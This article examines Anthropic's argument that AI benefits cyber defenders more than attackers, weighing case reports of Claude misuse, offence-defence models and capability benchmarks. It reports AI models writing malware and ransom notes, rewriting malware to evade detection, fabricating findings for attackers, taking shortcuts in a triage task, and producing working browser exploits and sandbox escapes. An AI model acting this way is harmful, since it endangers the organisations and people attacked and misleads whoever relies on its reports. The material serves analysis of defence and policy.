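# Anthropic's position that AI helps cyber defenders as well as attackers

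## What Anthropic claims and the reasoning behind it

Anthropic, the American artificial intelligence company that makes the Claude models, argues that the skills that let an AI model break into computer systems also let it protect them. It says attackers may benefit first but expects defenders to benefit more in the long run, so it urges defenders to adopt the technology quickly. Its staff have argued versions of this since 2025 in research posts, in testimony to the US Congress and at conferences. Anthropic also sells the tools it recommends, so its claims need independent support.

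Much of the technical case comes from the Frontier Red Team, the Anthropic group that tests models for dangerous capabilities. (In security, a red team plays the attacker to find weaknesses.) Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page describes the group's mission as producing evidence of emerging risks and prototyping defences against them. Logan Graham, who leads the group, told Congress that its job is to build an early warning system and that it has tracked AI hacking skills since late 2022 (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026).

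### From flaw to fix

A vulnerability is a flaw in software, or in its setup, that someone could use to break in or cause damage. It is called a zero-day if the software's developers don't yet know about it. To take advantage of a vulnerability, an attacker needs an exploit, a working method or program that uses the flaw to make a system do what they want. Writing one can take a skilled person days or weeks.

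Defenders first have to triage each report, checking whether the flaw is real and how serious it is. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the developers privately and gives them time, usually 90 days, to fix the flaw before it is made public. The fix, a software change called a patch, protects users only once they install it. A flaw can therefore remain exploitable for months after a well-meaning person has found it.

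### Four claims

Anthropic's position breaks down into four claims:

1. The skills are dual-use, meaning useful for both harmful and protective purposes.
2. Attackers already use AI models.
3. Defenders should gain more than attackers in the long run.
4. Before that comes a transition period, when AI finds vulnerabilities faster than people fix them. Attackers may do better during it, so defenders must adopt AI now.

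Most of the disagreement is about the long-run forecast. The advice to hurry does not depend on it, because defenders would need good tools even more if they were at a lasting disadvantage.

Anthropic's own training history gives the dual-use claim some support. Before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, a small research team worked on the model's ability to find vulnerabilities, patch them and test simulated networks for weaknesses. *Building AI for cyber defenders* (Anthropic, 2025) says the team avoided work that clearly favours offence, such as advanced exploitation or writing malware. In April 2026 the company announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that Anthropic at first gave it only to selected defenders. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) says nobody had trained the model specifically to write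 exploits. The skill came with general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model better at patching. A month earlier, the team had written that Claude Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them.

Anthropic has published several rounds of cases of attackers misusing AI, including an extortion scheme and an espionage campaign that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The latest round, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

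### How the position changed

The early version of Anthropic's position was more optimistic about the present. Anthropic's Jason Clinton sat on a panel with people from OpenAI and Google at the RSA Conference 2025, a large industry meeting. According to the training organisation SANS, he had joined Anthropic in April 2023 as its first chief information security officer, after more than a decade at Google. Conference Intel's machine-written summary, *Shaping the Future of AI Security Through Collaboration* (2025), says the panel's consensus was that defenders were ahead but quickly running out of time.

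Later that year, in the Las Vegas talk *Securing the AI-Powered Future*, Clinton (2025) focused more on attackers. Clinton worried that an unskilled hacker could spend $100 on model use and reproduce an attack as complex as the one on Colonial Pipeline, the US fuel pipeline operator. In response, Clinton proposed using models at every stage of software development. One would look for bugs while the programmer types, another would look for them at code review, and a third would attack the finished program in a test environment before release. Clinton guessed that human code review is about 25% effective, so a model that was 50% effective would be an obvious improvement.

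The Frontier Red Team published "Building AI for cyber defenders" on its own site on 29 September 2025, and Anthropic posted it on its main site on 3 October. The team called the moment an "inflection point" and argued that defenders should not cede the advantage from AI to attackers and criminals. Anthropic would keep catching misuse, but the team thought building AI for defenders would scale better. The team did not predict who would win and conceded that many of the model's abilities did not yet match those of security professionals.

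Graham testified to two House subcommittees on 17 December 2025, a few weeks after Anthropic made the Chinese espionage campaign public, and asked for three things. First, Graham wanted the government to test models rapidly for national security risks, and Congress to establish in law the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already does such testing by voluntary agreement. Second, Graham wanted better channels for AI companies and the government to share signs of misuse. Third, Graham wanted industry to get useful models to defenders.

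Graham also argued for export controls on advanced chips. The Chinese group had used an American model because American models were the best available, which let Anthropic spot the campaign, stop it and warn the authorities. If Chinese developers had enough chips to train equally capable models, attackers could use those instead, without Anthropic's safeguards and where Anthropic could not detect them. On this argument, defenders' prospects depend on who owns the best models, a condition missing from simpler statements of the position.

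When Mythos Preview was announced on 7 April 2026, Carlini and colleagues predicted that language models would benefit defenders more than attackers once security reached a new equilibrium, because defenders would direct resources more efficiently and fix bugs before new code ships. They wrote that attackers could have the advantage in the short term "if frontier labs aren't careful about how they release these models", and that the transition might be tumultuous regardless. Anthropic therefore set up Project Glasswing, which gives such models to organisations that maintain critical software so that they can start repairs before similar models spread.

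Clinton, by then deputy chief information security officer, made the most far-reaching claim in the abstract for a keynote at the Confidential Computing Summit in San Francisco on 24 June 2026. Clinton (2026) predicted that in two to five years software would stop shipping with security bugs because a Mythos-class model would check every release, and called this "the permanent defender advantage". In the slides, *The Permanent Defender Advantage has a Single Point of Failure*, Clinton (2026) briefly argued that software can go wrong in only so many ways that are useful to an attacker. Clinton expected the change to take longer for critical infrastructure and for operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment such as power grids.

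*Anthropic: The Defender Advantage* (Converge Digest, 2026) reported from the event that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run outside the developer's control, trailed the best proprietary models in advanced hacking skills by roughly 7 to 10 months. In the keynote, Clinton treated this lag as a deadline and urged organisations to speed up repairs, bring AI into their monitoring and rebuild networks on the assumption that an intruder will get in.

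Clinton's two timescales do not fit together well. Counting from the keynote, a model with these skills would become available for anyone to download between January and April 2027, while the bug-free software would arrive between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Attackers would therefore have the tool for at least 14 months, and possibly more than four years, while plenty of software still has the flaws. The word "permanent" is also hard to reconcile with Clinton's warning that the advantage "inverts overnight" if the model's weights, the files that make it work, ever leak. An open-weight model of equal skill would give attackers much the same capability without a leak. Clinton may expect defenders to have something better by then, but in that case the advantage is a lead of some months that someone has to keep renewing.

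Anthropic sounded more sober by the autumn. In October it launched a programme for critical infrastructure and open-source software. Anthropic (2026), in *Introducing the Anthropic Cyber Mission*, acknowledged that Glasswing's partners had found many vulnerabilities but had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. Finding flaws had become easier than reducing the risk they posed. At the end of November, Anthropic delayed its latest frontier model by six weeks to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported chief executive Dario Amodei as saying that the delay could grow if progress by January did not satisfy the company. The delay is at least consistent with the April post, in which Anthropic said the short-term outcome would depend on careful release.

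### Why the hurry

The simplest reason for defenders to move quickly is that attackers will not slow down if defenders wait. Graham told Congress that defenders had to secure systems faster than anyone could attack them.

Learning to use the models well also takes time, and Carlini and colleagues admit that they are still working it out themselves. Much of the skill is in deciding how to divide a large program among many agents (AI models that use tools and take many steps towards a goal with little human input), how to weed out trivial findings, and who checks the rest. An organisation that works this out with a weaker model can switch to a stronger one later. Carlini and colleagues cite cryptography as a precedent for moving early, since the competition for the SHA-3 standard opened in 2006 although nobody had broken its predecessor.

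Defenders also do not need the restricted models to begin. Using Opus 4.6, which was generally available, the team found serious vulnerabilities almost everywhere it looked, including in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. The team thought companies and projects that had never tried such tools could find many hundreds.

The April post recommends faster patching as well as more use of AI. A published patch shows an attacker where the old flaw was, and Mythos Preview could turn a public notice and the corresponding code change into a working exploit without human help. So the team wants automatic updates wherever possible and shorter deadlines for installing security fixes. An organisation that bought the scanning tools but kept its old patching schedule would probably miss the more useful part of the advice.

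Adopting AI hastily in defence also has drawbacks. At the RSAC 2026 conference, Adam Pennington of the research organisation MITRE urged caution about using AI directly in defence. Pennington oversees ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attackers' techniques. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) quotes Pennington on false positives, which have always been a problem when applying machine learning to defence. Each false alarm takes up time that someone could spend fixing a real flaw.

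### The fuzzer analogy

Carlini and colleagues support the long-run claim with the history of fuzzers, tools that feed a program huge numbers of random inputs to find ones that crash it. When fuzzers first came into large-scale use, people feared that they would help attackers find vulnerabilities faster, and they did. But fuzzers are now a standard defensive tool, and a project called OSS-Fuzz runs them continually on important open-source software. The team expects language models to "eventually" follow the same course.

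The analogy is weak in one respect, because a fuzzer finds crashes but does not write exploits. Someone still had to work out whether a crash was useful and then build the attack. Few people could, and that shortage of skill protected everyone, including users who patched late. Mythos Preview can both find bugs and write exploits, and Anthropic engineers with no formal security training have asked it for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning. Models also give defenders something new, because they can write patches and fuzzers cannot. But an exploit works as soon as it is finished, while a patch has to be accepted by a maintainer, released and installed on every affected machine. The history of fuzzers shows that a bug-finding tool can end up helping defenders more than attackers, but it is much weaker evidence about a tool that also builds the attack.

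### What the theory predicts

A more general argument predates the current models. The offence-defence balance describes how much a technology helps attackers relative to defenders. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) concluded that for zero-days, as for ground invasions, more investment by both sides first favours the attacker and later the defender.

Their model of zero-days is small. A system has N vulnerabilities. The attacker puts in effort A and the defender effort D, in units chosen so that one unit buys one expected discovery. The attacker ends up with the flaws it has found and the defender has not, and the expected number is

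min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

If software has N flaws, and the attacker finds a share p of them and the defender a share q, the attacker is left with N × p × (1 − q) usable flaws. When both sides search only a little, they mostly find different flaws, so the attacker can use nearly everything it finds. The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that defensive bug-hunting therefore does little to deprive attackers of zero-days, and Garfinkel and Dafoe's model gives the same result at low levels of effort. But the number of flaws is finite, and a defender who searches hard enough finds almost all of them, leaving the attacker with almost none to use.

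In the model, a flaw counts as closed once the defender finds it. In practice someone also has to fix it, and the result depends heavily on how often that happens. The table below illustrates this with made-up numbers. It assumes that there are 100 flaws and that both sides independently find the same share of them, then varies the share of their findings that defenders fix.

| Share each side finds | Left open if defenders fix all they find | If they fix 80% | If they fix half |
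|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | about 9 | 9.5 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 30 | 37.5 |
| 0.99 | about 1 | about 21 | about 50 |

If defenders fix every flaw they find, exposure rises from 9 flaws to a peak of 25 and then falls to about 1. This matches Anthropic's account of a bad transition followed by a safer world. If they fix only half, exposure never falls. When defenders fix a fraction f of what they find, the number of flaws left open is N × p × (1 − f × p), which peaks at p = 1/(2f). If f is one half or less, that peak lies at or beyond the point where both sides find everything, so better tools keep increasing exposure. In this simple model, the long-run claim therefore depends mostly on how much defenders fix. For the 0.99 row to get back to the 9 open flaws of the first row, they would have to fix about 92% of what they find.

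Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that attackers' and defenders' discoveries are uncorrelated and that no new flaws appear in the meantime. Two sides using similar models might well find the same flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe show that this overlap favours the defender, but only if the defender fixes the flaws it finds. New flaws work against the defender, who wins decisively only by finding most of them faster than programmers add more.

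Clinton's forecast is strongest here. A flaw that a model catches before release never reaches users, so nobody has to install a patch, and the fixing rate in the table doesn't matter for that software. The argument is much weaker for old software that is already running and that no one is rewriting, which would explain why Clinton made an exception for critical infrastructure.

### Doubts from outside

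The table also gives both sides the same success rate, and *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gives a reason to doubt that. Automated security tools used to need little computing power, but the most capable AI needs a lot. If that continues, defenders may not be able to afford the best models across everything they have to protect, while an attacker can pick one part and spend heavily there. Suppose, again as an illustration, that attackers find 90% of the flaws in a component they target, and defenders with a thinly spread budget find and fix half. Then 45 of every 100 flaws are open to attack. Clinton expects the price of running models to fall, but whether defenders can afford such broad protection depends largely on whether the price falls faster than the best models' computing needs grow.

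CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says defenders could gain more from AI than attackers do if AI does its tasks reliably and defenders keep up with the faster pace of discovery. It calls that advantage "far from guaranteed".

The security technologist Bruce Schneier holds a view closer to Anthropic's. In *How AI can boost defenders* (Rosenblatt, 2026), an interview published by Google Cloud, he expects AI to favour defenders in the long term but attackers first, because old code is full of holes and criminals can adopt new tools without a procurement process. Once a defender fixes a flaw, it is gone for good. Google sells AI models, as Anthropic does, but the view is not limited to companies that sell them. *AI in Cyber Conflict*, from the Irregular Warfare Initiative, which publishes on military affairs, predicts the same order. *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*,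 an essay on Schneier's own website, is more pessimistic. It argues that defenders can no longer count on having time to patch, and that AI agents threaten to tip the balance completely towards attackers.

Schneier's remarks on money help explain the rate at which companies fix vulnerabilities. Many companies find it cheaper to stay vulnerable than to pay for security, because other people bear most of the cost of a breach. A better model changes that incentive only by making repairs cheaper.

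### Who profits

Anthropic earns money when defenders take its advice. Its *Defense at the pace threats now demand* advertises Claude Security, which scans code for vulnerabilities, validates what it finds and proposes patches. In 2025, the review attached to Conference Intel's summary of the RSA panel complained of an obvious conflict of interest because people from the companies building AI were assuring the audience that defenders had the advantage.

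In July 2026 some people accused Anthropic of wanting a ban on open-weight models to protect its business. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei (2026) replied that the company had never advocated a ban and that models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. Amodei's main worry was authoritarian governments building models more powerful than America's. The reply does not address the related complaint about selling defensive tools.

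Some of the company's conduct counts in its favour. Carlini and colleagues recommend other companies' models alongside Claude, and Anthropic scans open-source projects for free. The team also published cryptographic fingerprints of its reports on several flaws it could not yet disclose, so that outsiders can later confirm that the reports existed in April 2026. Keeping Mythos Preview off general sale presumably cost some revenue, though having a model too dangerous to sell is also good publicity for the company. The chip controls Graham asked for would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors as well as Chinese spies.

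## Case reports of attackers using Claude

Most of Anthropic's evidence that attackers already use AI comes from accounts on its own service. Its Threat Intelligence team looks for people misusing Claude, studies what they asked for and what the model produced, identifies linked accounts and bans them. The team shares technical details with partners and authorities, improves the company's detection systems and later publishes some of the cases.

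Automated safeguards flag some of the accounts, and investigators find others by searching or with help from outsiders. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025), for example, describes a tool for romance scammers that the team found through an independent researcher.

The team can read an attacker's instructions while the attack is still in preparation, which victims and police can rarely do. But it cannot see how people use other companies' models or open-weight ones, and the users it catches may be more careless than those it misses. Anthropic says it chooses the most notable and novel cases to publish, so they are not a fair sample of those the team catches. The reports are therefore good evidence that a type of misuse happens, but they give little indication of how common it is.

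### Extortion, hiring fraud and ransomware

The August 2025 report opens with a criminal who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to steal data and threaten to publish it. By Anthropic's count, the operation may have affected at least 17 organisations in a single month, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. Claude searched for exposed systems, helped the operator move through victims' networks, wrote malware and sorted the stolen files. It also studied victims' finances to suggest ransom amounts, and drafted the ransom notes. The demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, and Anthropic gives no figure for payments. Security researchers use the term "vibe hacking" for attacks in which the operator sets the goal and leaves much of the rest to the model.

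Better vulnerability scanning would have helped some of these victims, because the operator searched for flawed remote-access systems. It would have helped less against the stolen passwords that the operator used once inside. An organisation has to counter those by limiting what each account can reach and detecting unusual logins. Anthropic concluded that defence becomes harder as AI-generated attacks adapt to defensive measures in real time. In this case, when a security product caught one of the malicious programs, Claude suggested new ways to disguise it.

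The second case involves hardly any hacking. North Korea places workers in foreign technology companies under false identities, which earns the government hundreds of millions of dollars a year for its weapons programmes, according to the FBI. Anthropic found such workers using Claude to invent career histories, tailor applications, prepare for interviews and then do the job. Frontend development, which is building the parts of a website or app that users see, made up 61% of the activity. General programming and scripting made up 26%, interview preparation 10% and server-side (backend) development 3%. About 80% of the use was consistent with someone already employed.

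Roughly nine-tenths of what these workers did with Claude was ordinary programming. A tool that finds software flaws doesn't help here, because the employer's software may have none. The employer has hired the wrong person, and the remedy is to check applicants' identities more carefully.

Anthropic claims that these workers do not appear able to write code, fix errors or even communicate professionally without Claude. North Korea used to train such workers for years at elite universities, so if Anthropic is right, AI has removed a training bottleneck. Some of the workers' questions do suggest very little experience. One person asked how to use Outlook, and another asked what a smiley meant. But Anthropic is inferring what people could not do from what they asked for help with, and many competent programmers also give Claude routine work. Anthropic does not compare these workers with similar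 workers who had no such help, so its evidence does not show how many would have lost their jobs without Claude.

The same doubt applies to the third case, a UK-based seller of ransomware, which is software that locks a victim's files until they pay. The seller had advertised on criminal forums since at least January 2025. The basic program cost $400, a kit with management tools cost $800, and a tool for hiding programs from antivirus software cost $1,200. Anthropic judged that the seller could not build or repair the difficult parts without Claude. The adverts are evidence, independent of the seller's prompts, that the product was on the market. The number of buyers is unknown, and they still have the program after the seller is banned. Good offline backups help an organisation withstand such a program, whoever wrote it.

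Detection was uneven across the shorter cases in the same report. In one, a Chinese group used Claude during a nine-month campaign against Vietnamese infrastructure, for 12 of the 14 broad categories of attacker behaviour in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. The group appears to have broken into telecommunications companies, government databases and agricultural management systems. Investigators found the group's activity by searching for it, and afterwards built automatic detection for such activity.

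Automated checks stopped a North Korean group before it had sent Claude any prompts. The group created four accounts in October 2024. Anthropic's systems immediately banned two, and the group abandoned the others. This success did not end the group's wider campaign, which tricks software developers with fake job offers. The campaign went on to produce new malware, and outside researchers have counted more than 140 victims.

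### The espionage campaign and its critics

The Chinese espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 relied on Claude far more heavily. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Investigators confirmed a handful of break-ins.

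The group had built a framework that gave Claude tasks and tracked the results. People chose the targets and approved important steps, such as moving from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them. Anthropic estimated that AI carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its work. In its summary post of the same title, Anthropic put the number of critical human decisions at perhaps four to six per hacking campaign.

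Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that, on a preliminary estimate, Claude had done the work of a ten-person team under one operator. But the 80 to 90% figure appears to cover running the attacks, not preparing them. In CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence work, said that building the framework was the hardest part and took a lot of human effort. A group without good engineers could not simply have copied the method at the time.

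Claude also frequently overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, reporting passwords that did not work or presenting public information as a discovery. The attackers had to check everything, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Toby Murray, a computer scientist at the University of Melbourne, thought these errors might explain why so few of the break-ins succeeded (Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*). But a low success rate is not very reassuring if each attempt takes the attacker a few minutes of attention. The organizations breached included major technology companies and government agencies.

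Many security researchers were unimpressed, mainly because Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise. These are traces, such as the addresses of an attacker's computers, that let other organisations check whether the same attacker has been in their systems. Murray pointed out that a company reading the report could not tell whether it had been a victim. The British researcher Kevin Beaumont told followers that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that defenders could already detect them. Klein told CyberScoop in response that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others with which it has agreements. Private sharing helps those organisations but not others, and it does not let outsiders check Anthropic's account.

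Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign, but wrote that outsiders didn't know which tasks AI had accelerated, how often humans had stepped in, or what ordinary tools could have done. heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes harsher critics. The researcher Daniel Card called the affair "a marketing stunt", and Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, doubted that the attackers could get more out of the models than anyone else can.

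Anthropic also weakened its account by getting a striking number wrong. It originally wrote in its post that Claude made thousands of requests per second. A day later, it corrected this to thousands of requests in total, often several per second. That is still faster than a person can work, but it is a much smaller claim.

Easterly's questions seem to me the right ones to ask, and none of the critics above shows that the intrusions did not happen. Beaumont's objection is mildly good news for defenders. If the attackers used familiar tools, familiar defences should catch many of them, provided organisations have them in place and can respond quickly enough. Graham agreed that Anthropic had seen no new methods of attack.

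Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that a state-backed group that wanted secrecy would probably have built something in-house instead of using an American model whose maker was watching. Saade suggested that the group wanted to be noticed, as a message to Washington, whereas Graham thought it simply wanted the best model. If Saade is right, the campaign is a poor guide to what spies do when they want to stay hidden, and Anthropic may never see those operations.

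### A year of banned accounts

A few dramatic cases are too small a sample to show what attackers usually want from a model. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarized what each user had done and matched each summary to techniques in the ATT&CK catalogue, producing 13,873 observations.

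Most of the 832 users wanted help preparing for an attack. About 560 sought help writing malware, and 84% wanted to hide from security tools. Only 54 used Claude to move from one machine to another inside a victim's network. Eighty percent of the users misused Claude Code.

Guru and colleagues scored each account's risk from 0 to 100 based on the threat the user posed, how much the model contributed, and the actual or possible damage. The most alarming result is that the share of accounts scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. More users were asking for help with live break-ins.

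Some of this rise could come from how it was measured. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. They also chose accounts whose activity they could describe in enough detail, so the average risk score would rise if investigators got better at documenting live attacks, even if attackers behaved as before. Anthropic itself devised the score, and an account can score highly even if no one has found a victim. Guru and colleagues also say that the number of attackers using AI is growing, which may well be true, but a selected set of banned accounts cannot establish it.

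Technical skill was only weakly related to the rest of the risk score, with a correlation of 0.28. The 2025 espionage group scored the maximum of 100, yet it used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk users. It stood out because of the framework that joined those techniques together. Security teams often judge how worried to be by how skilled an intruder looks, and AI has made that a less reliable guide.

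### The cases of September 2026

Anthropic's report of 10 September 2026 describes many more operations. It covers seven kinds of misuse, including hacking, propaganda, surveillance and weapons development.

Its leading hacking case involves a Russian espionage group whose activity, Anthropic says, is consistent with public reporting on the group known as Midnight Blizzard. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and was particularly interested in military drones. It also stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government body. When a security product detected one of the group's malicious programs, AI agents rewrote the program until the product no longer detected it.

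Defenders have long forced spies to build new tools by learning to recognise the old ones. Anthropic argues that AI has, at least in theory, shifted this burden onto the defenders. The argument develops its August 2025 warning about attacks that adapt. Defenders who rely on recognising known programs are the most exposed, while those who watch for suspicious behaviour should be less so.

Criminals used similar methods to make money. Anthropic caught several people whom it suspects of belonging to ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding payment to keep it private. One break-in went from one stolen credential to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Another, at a software provider, exposed the data of roughly 200 of its customers. The skill of finding flaws can also help defenders, and one of the attackers claimed to have collected rewards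 of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to two of the companies they had robbed and extorted.

The case most relevant to zero-days involves a Chinese-speaking group, probably in Changsha, China, that included two undergraduates. It targeted about fifty organisations and also had Claude search for unknown flaws around the clock. One automated search of network equipment produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. The group also used its own test lab to confirm several previously unknown flaws in a major security product. Anthropic's remedy fits this problem well, since a manufacturer could run the same kind of search on its own products and fix the flaws, provided it found them before attackers did.

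A single French-speaking hacker with political motives targeted 42 organisations connected with European politics and broke into at least 14. The hacker then built a site where visitors could search by name for people affiliated with a political movement. A China-based company ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played thousands of invented people, and at least 25,000 users talked to them in two weeks. Like the North Korean workers' activity, the dating app operation didn't depend on a software flaw that someone could patch.

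Anthropic draws two main conclusions from the hacking cases. First, attackers no longer need much skill or a large team to run a sophisticated operation, partly because anyone can download frameworks with some of the capabilities that the 2025 espionage group had to build. Second, AI is doing more of the work on its own, although people still choose the targets, review the results and decide how to make money from them. More autonomy did not always mean more harm, since a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins.

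The attackers mostly used old methods, such as stealing passwords, phishing and exploiting unpatched systems. This matters for the long-run forecast because Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of zero-days covers only one route into a system. Even if defenders had found every flaw, attackers could still use stolen passwords and trick employees. Anthropic could reply that AI can help to spot those attacks too, but that claim is separate from the one about fixing bugs and needs its own evidence.

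Adopting AI also gives defenders something new to protect. Several of the attackers stole the keys companies use to access and pay for AI models, then ran further attacks at the victims' expense. One Russian-speaking criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model. The attempt failed, and Anthropic says nobody broke into its own systems. A company that follows the advice to adopt AI quickly should guard these keys as carefully as its passwords.

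The September report addresses part of the 2025 criticism by publishing indicators of compromise for several cases. In July 2026, Microsoft had already described the Russian group's method of attacking hotel guests through Wi-Fi systems. This makes it more likely that Anthropic's account of the attack is correct, but it does not establish how much AI contributed. Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) described the misuse as alleged and the Russian link as suspected.

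### How far bans and monitoring go

Anthropic banned the accounts in all of these cases and usually changed its monitoring. After the extortion case, it began building an automated filter, called a classifier, for that type of activity. It improved how it matches accounts against known warning signs in response to the North Korean workers, and added new checks for malware in response to the ransomware seller. According to Guru and colleagues, by June 2026 Anthropic's most capable models were blocking some requests, such as those for ransomware, as they came in.

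Graham testified that Anthropic detected the 2025 espionage campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed attack, then spent ten days mapping it and warning victims. Its investigators used Claude extensively to analyze the data. Anthropic cites this example of the same model helping both sides when explaining why it keeps releasing models that attackers can misuse. But the company has not published how much time Claude saved or how many mistakes it made, and a model that invented results for the attackers could presumably do so for investigators. Anthropic could also read the attackers' prompts, a great advantage that most defenders lack.

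None of the hacking cases in the September 2026 report involved Anthropic's strongest models, Claude Fable and Mythos. Anthropic cites the safeguards on these models as a reason. Limits on who could use Mythos probably helped too. Some misuse may also have gone unnoticed.

Banning a user also does not always stop the activity. Anthropic describes a service that resold access to Claude and returned within days of a ban in May 2026. In another case, a consultant had used Claude to build a phone surveillance system for Mali's state intelligence service. The ban stopped the consultant from developing it further with Claude, but the finished system stayed in use because it ran on the agency's own computers with a different model.

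## Tests of what the models can find, exploit and fix

Anthropic's case reports cover only the attackers it catches. In a controlled test, researchers give every model the same task and count the failures too. This makes it easier to see how fast the models' cyber skills are improving, and whether defensive skills can improve without offensive ones.

The simplest tests are hacking puzzles called capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a program or decode a file to find hidden text. Cybench is a set of 40 such puzzles from professional competitions. CyberGym uses 1,507 past flaws in real open-source software. The model gets the code and a description of a flaw, and has to write an input that crashes the program. In exploit-writing tests, the model has to go beyond a crash and use the flaw to take control of the program. The most realistic tests use cyber ranges, simulated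 networks where the model starts with some initial access and has to reach a protected target.

For Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), researchers gathered about fifteen tests of these kinds. Only one was explicitly about defence.

### Training a model for defence

Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was Anthropic's first deliberate attempt to train a model for defence without working on the most clearly offensive skills.

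Anthropic reported that the model solved 76.5% of Cybench challenges when it had ten attempts at each, compared with 35.9% for Claude Sonnet 3.7, which was seven months older. It solved more challenges with one attempt at each than Claude Opus 4.1, which was only two months older, solved with ten. In one challenge, the model had to find malware in recorded network traffic, extract it and decrypt it. It took 38 minutes, and Anthropic estimated that a skilled person would have needed at least an hour.

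On CyberGym, Sonnet 4.5 reproduced 28.9% of the flaws under a limit of $2 per flaw. With 30 attempts per flaw, which cost about $45 in total, it reproduced 66.7%. Sometimes the model's input also crashed the repaired version of the program, which meant the input had triggered a different flaw. The model found new flaws this way in 5% of targets with one attempt and in over 33% with 30.

The new-flaw figures are an odd measure of how well a model finds bugs, because the model was trying to find a different flaw that had been described to it. In the system card, the document that describes a model's tests, Anthropic said that newer models found fewer new flaws than older ones when each had 30 attempts. Anthropic thought this was because the newer models had become better at finding the described flaw.

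The targets must differ greatly in difficulty. If every attempt on every target had an independent 5% chance of success, the model would fail all 30 attempts on 0.95³⁰ of the targets, or about 21%, and succeed at least once on the other 79%. It actually succeeded on about a third. One simple pattern that fits is a 15% chance per attempt on a third of the targets and no chance on the rest. The two settings differed, but Anthropic relaxed the $2 limit for the repeated runs, which should if anything have helped the model.

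Attackers and defenders can both pay for repeated attempts, and $45 is little money to a criminal or a company. But extra attempts stop helping once the easy targets run out, and finding more then takes a better model or method. Both sides will also tend to find the same easy flaws. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, this overlap helps defenders only if they fix those flaws.

The patching test therefore bears most directly on Anthropic's long-run claim, and it was the least developed. Sonnet 4.5 wrote a patch for each flaw from a description of it and details of the crash. Claude then compared each patch with the one a human had written, and judged 15% to be equivalent. That figure may be too low, because programmers can often fix a flaw in several valid ways and the test counted only patches equivalent to the human one. Anthropic's staff checked only some of the highest-scoring patches by hand,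 so the check gives little evidence of how many of the others would have worked. Using Claude to grade Claude's patches could also have made the figure too high or too low.

Anthropic described one example of triage but gave no score. Sonnet 4.5 had produced 197 crashes, which Anthropic estimated would take 1.5 to 10 days to assess manually. The model built a sorting tool over about three hours and 30 rounds of revision, and the tool picked out six promising candidates. When Anthropic asked the model to assess all 197 crashes in one go, it took shortcuts and did worse.

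The model was still a limited attacker. It scored close to zero on the hardest private challenges that Anthropic developed with the security company Irregular. On five simulated networks, neither it nor any earlier Claude model in the test captured any important assets. Anthropic called this a critical gap in the model's ability to carry out a whole attack mostly by itself.

### Whether the two kinds of skill can be separated

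If developers could train defensive skills without offensive ones, they could help defenders at little risk. For a few weeks in early 2026, the evidence looked encouraging. Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4.6 to write exploits for flaws the model had found in the Firefox browser. Several hundred runs, costing about $4,000, produced two exploits. Anthropic wrote in March that this gave defenders the advantage, but that the gap between the model's ability to find flaws and its ability to exploit them was unlikely to last very long.

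About a month later, Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, which had no special training in writing exploits. The model wrote 181 working exploits and gained partial control in 29 other cases.

The 181 exploits worked on a stand-in for Firefox without the browser's sandbox, the barrier that keeps a hijacked web page away from the rest of the machine, so on their own they could not take over someone's computer. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had already patched the flaws. Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) quotes a Mozilla employee as saying that a single flaw, even a serious one, is not enough, because an attacker would have to chain it with others. In separate work, Mythos Preview did chain four flaws into a browser exploit that escaped both the browser's sandbox and the operating system's.

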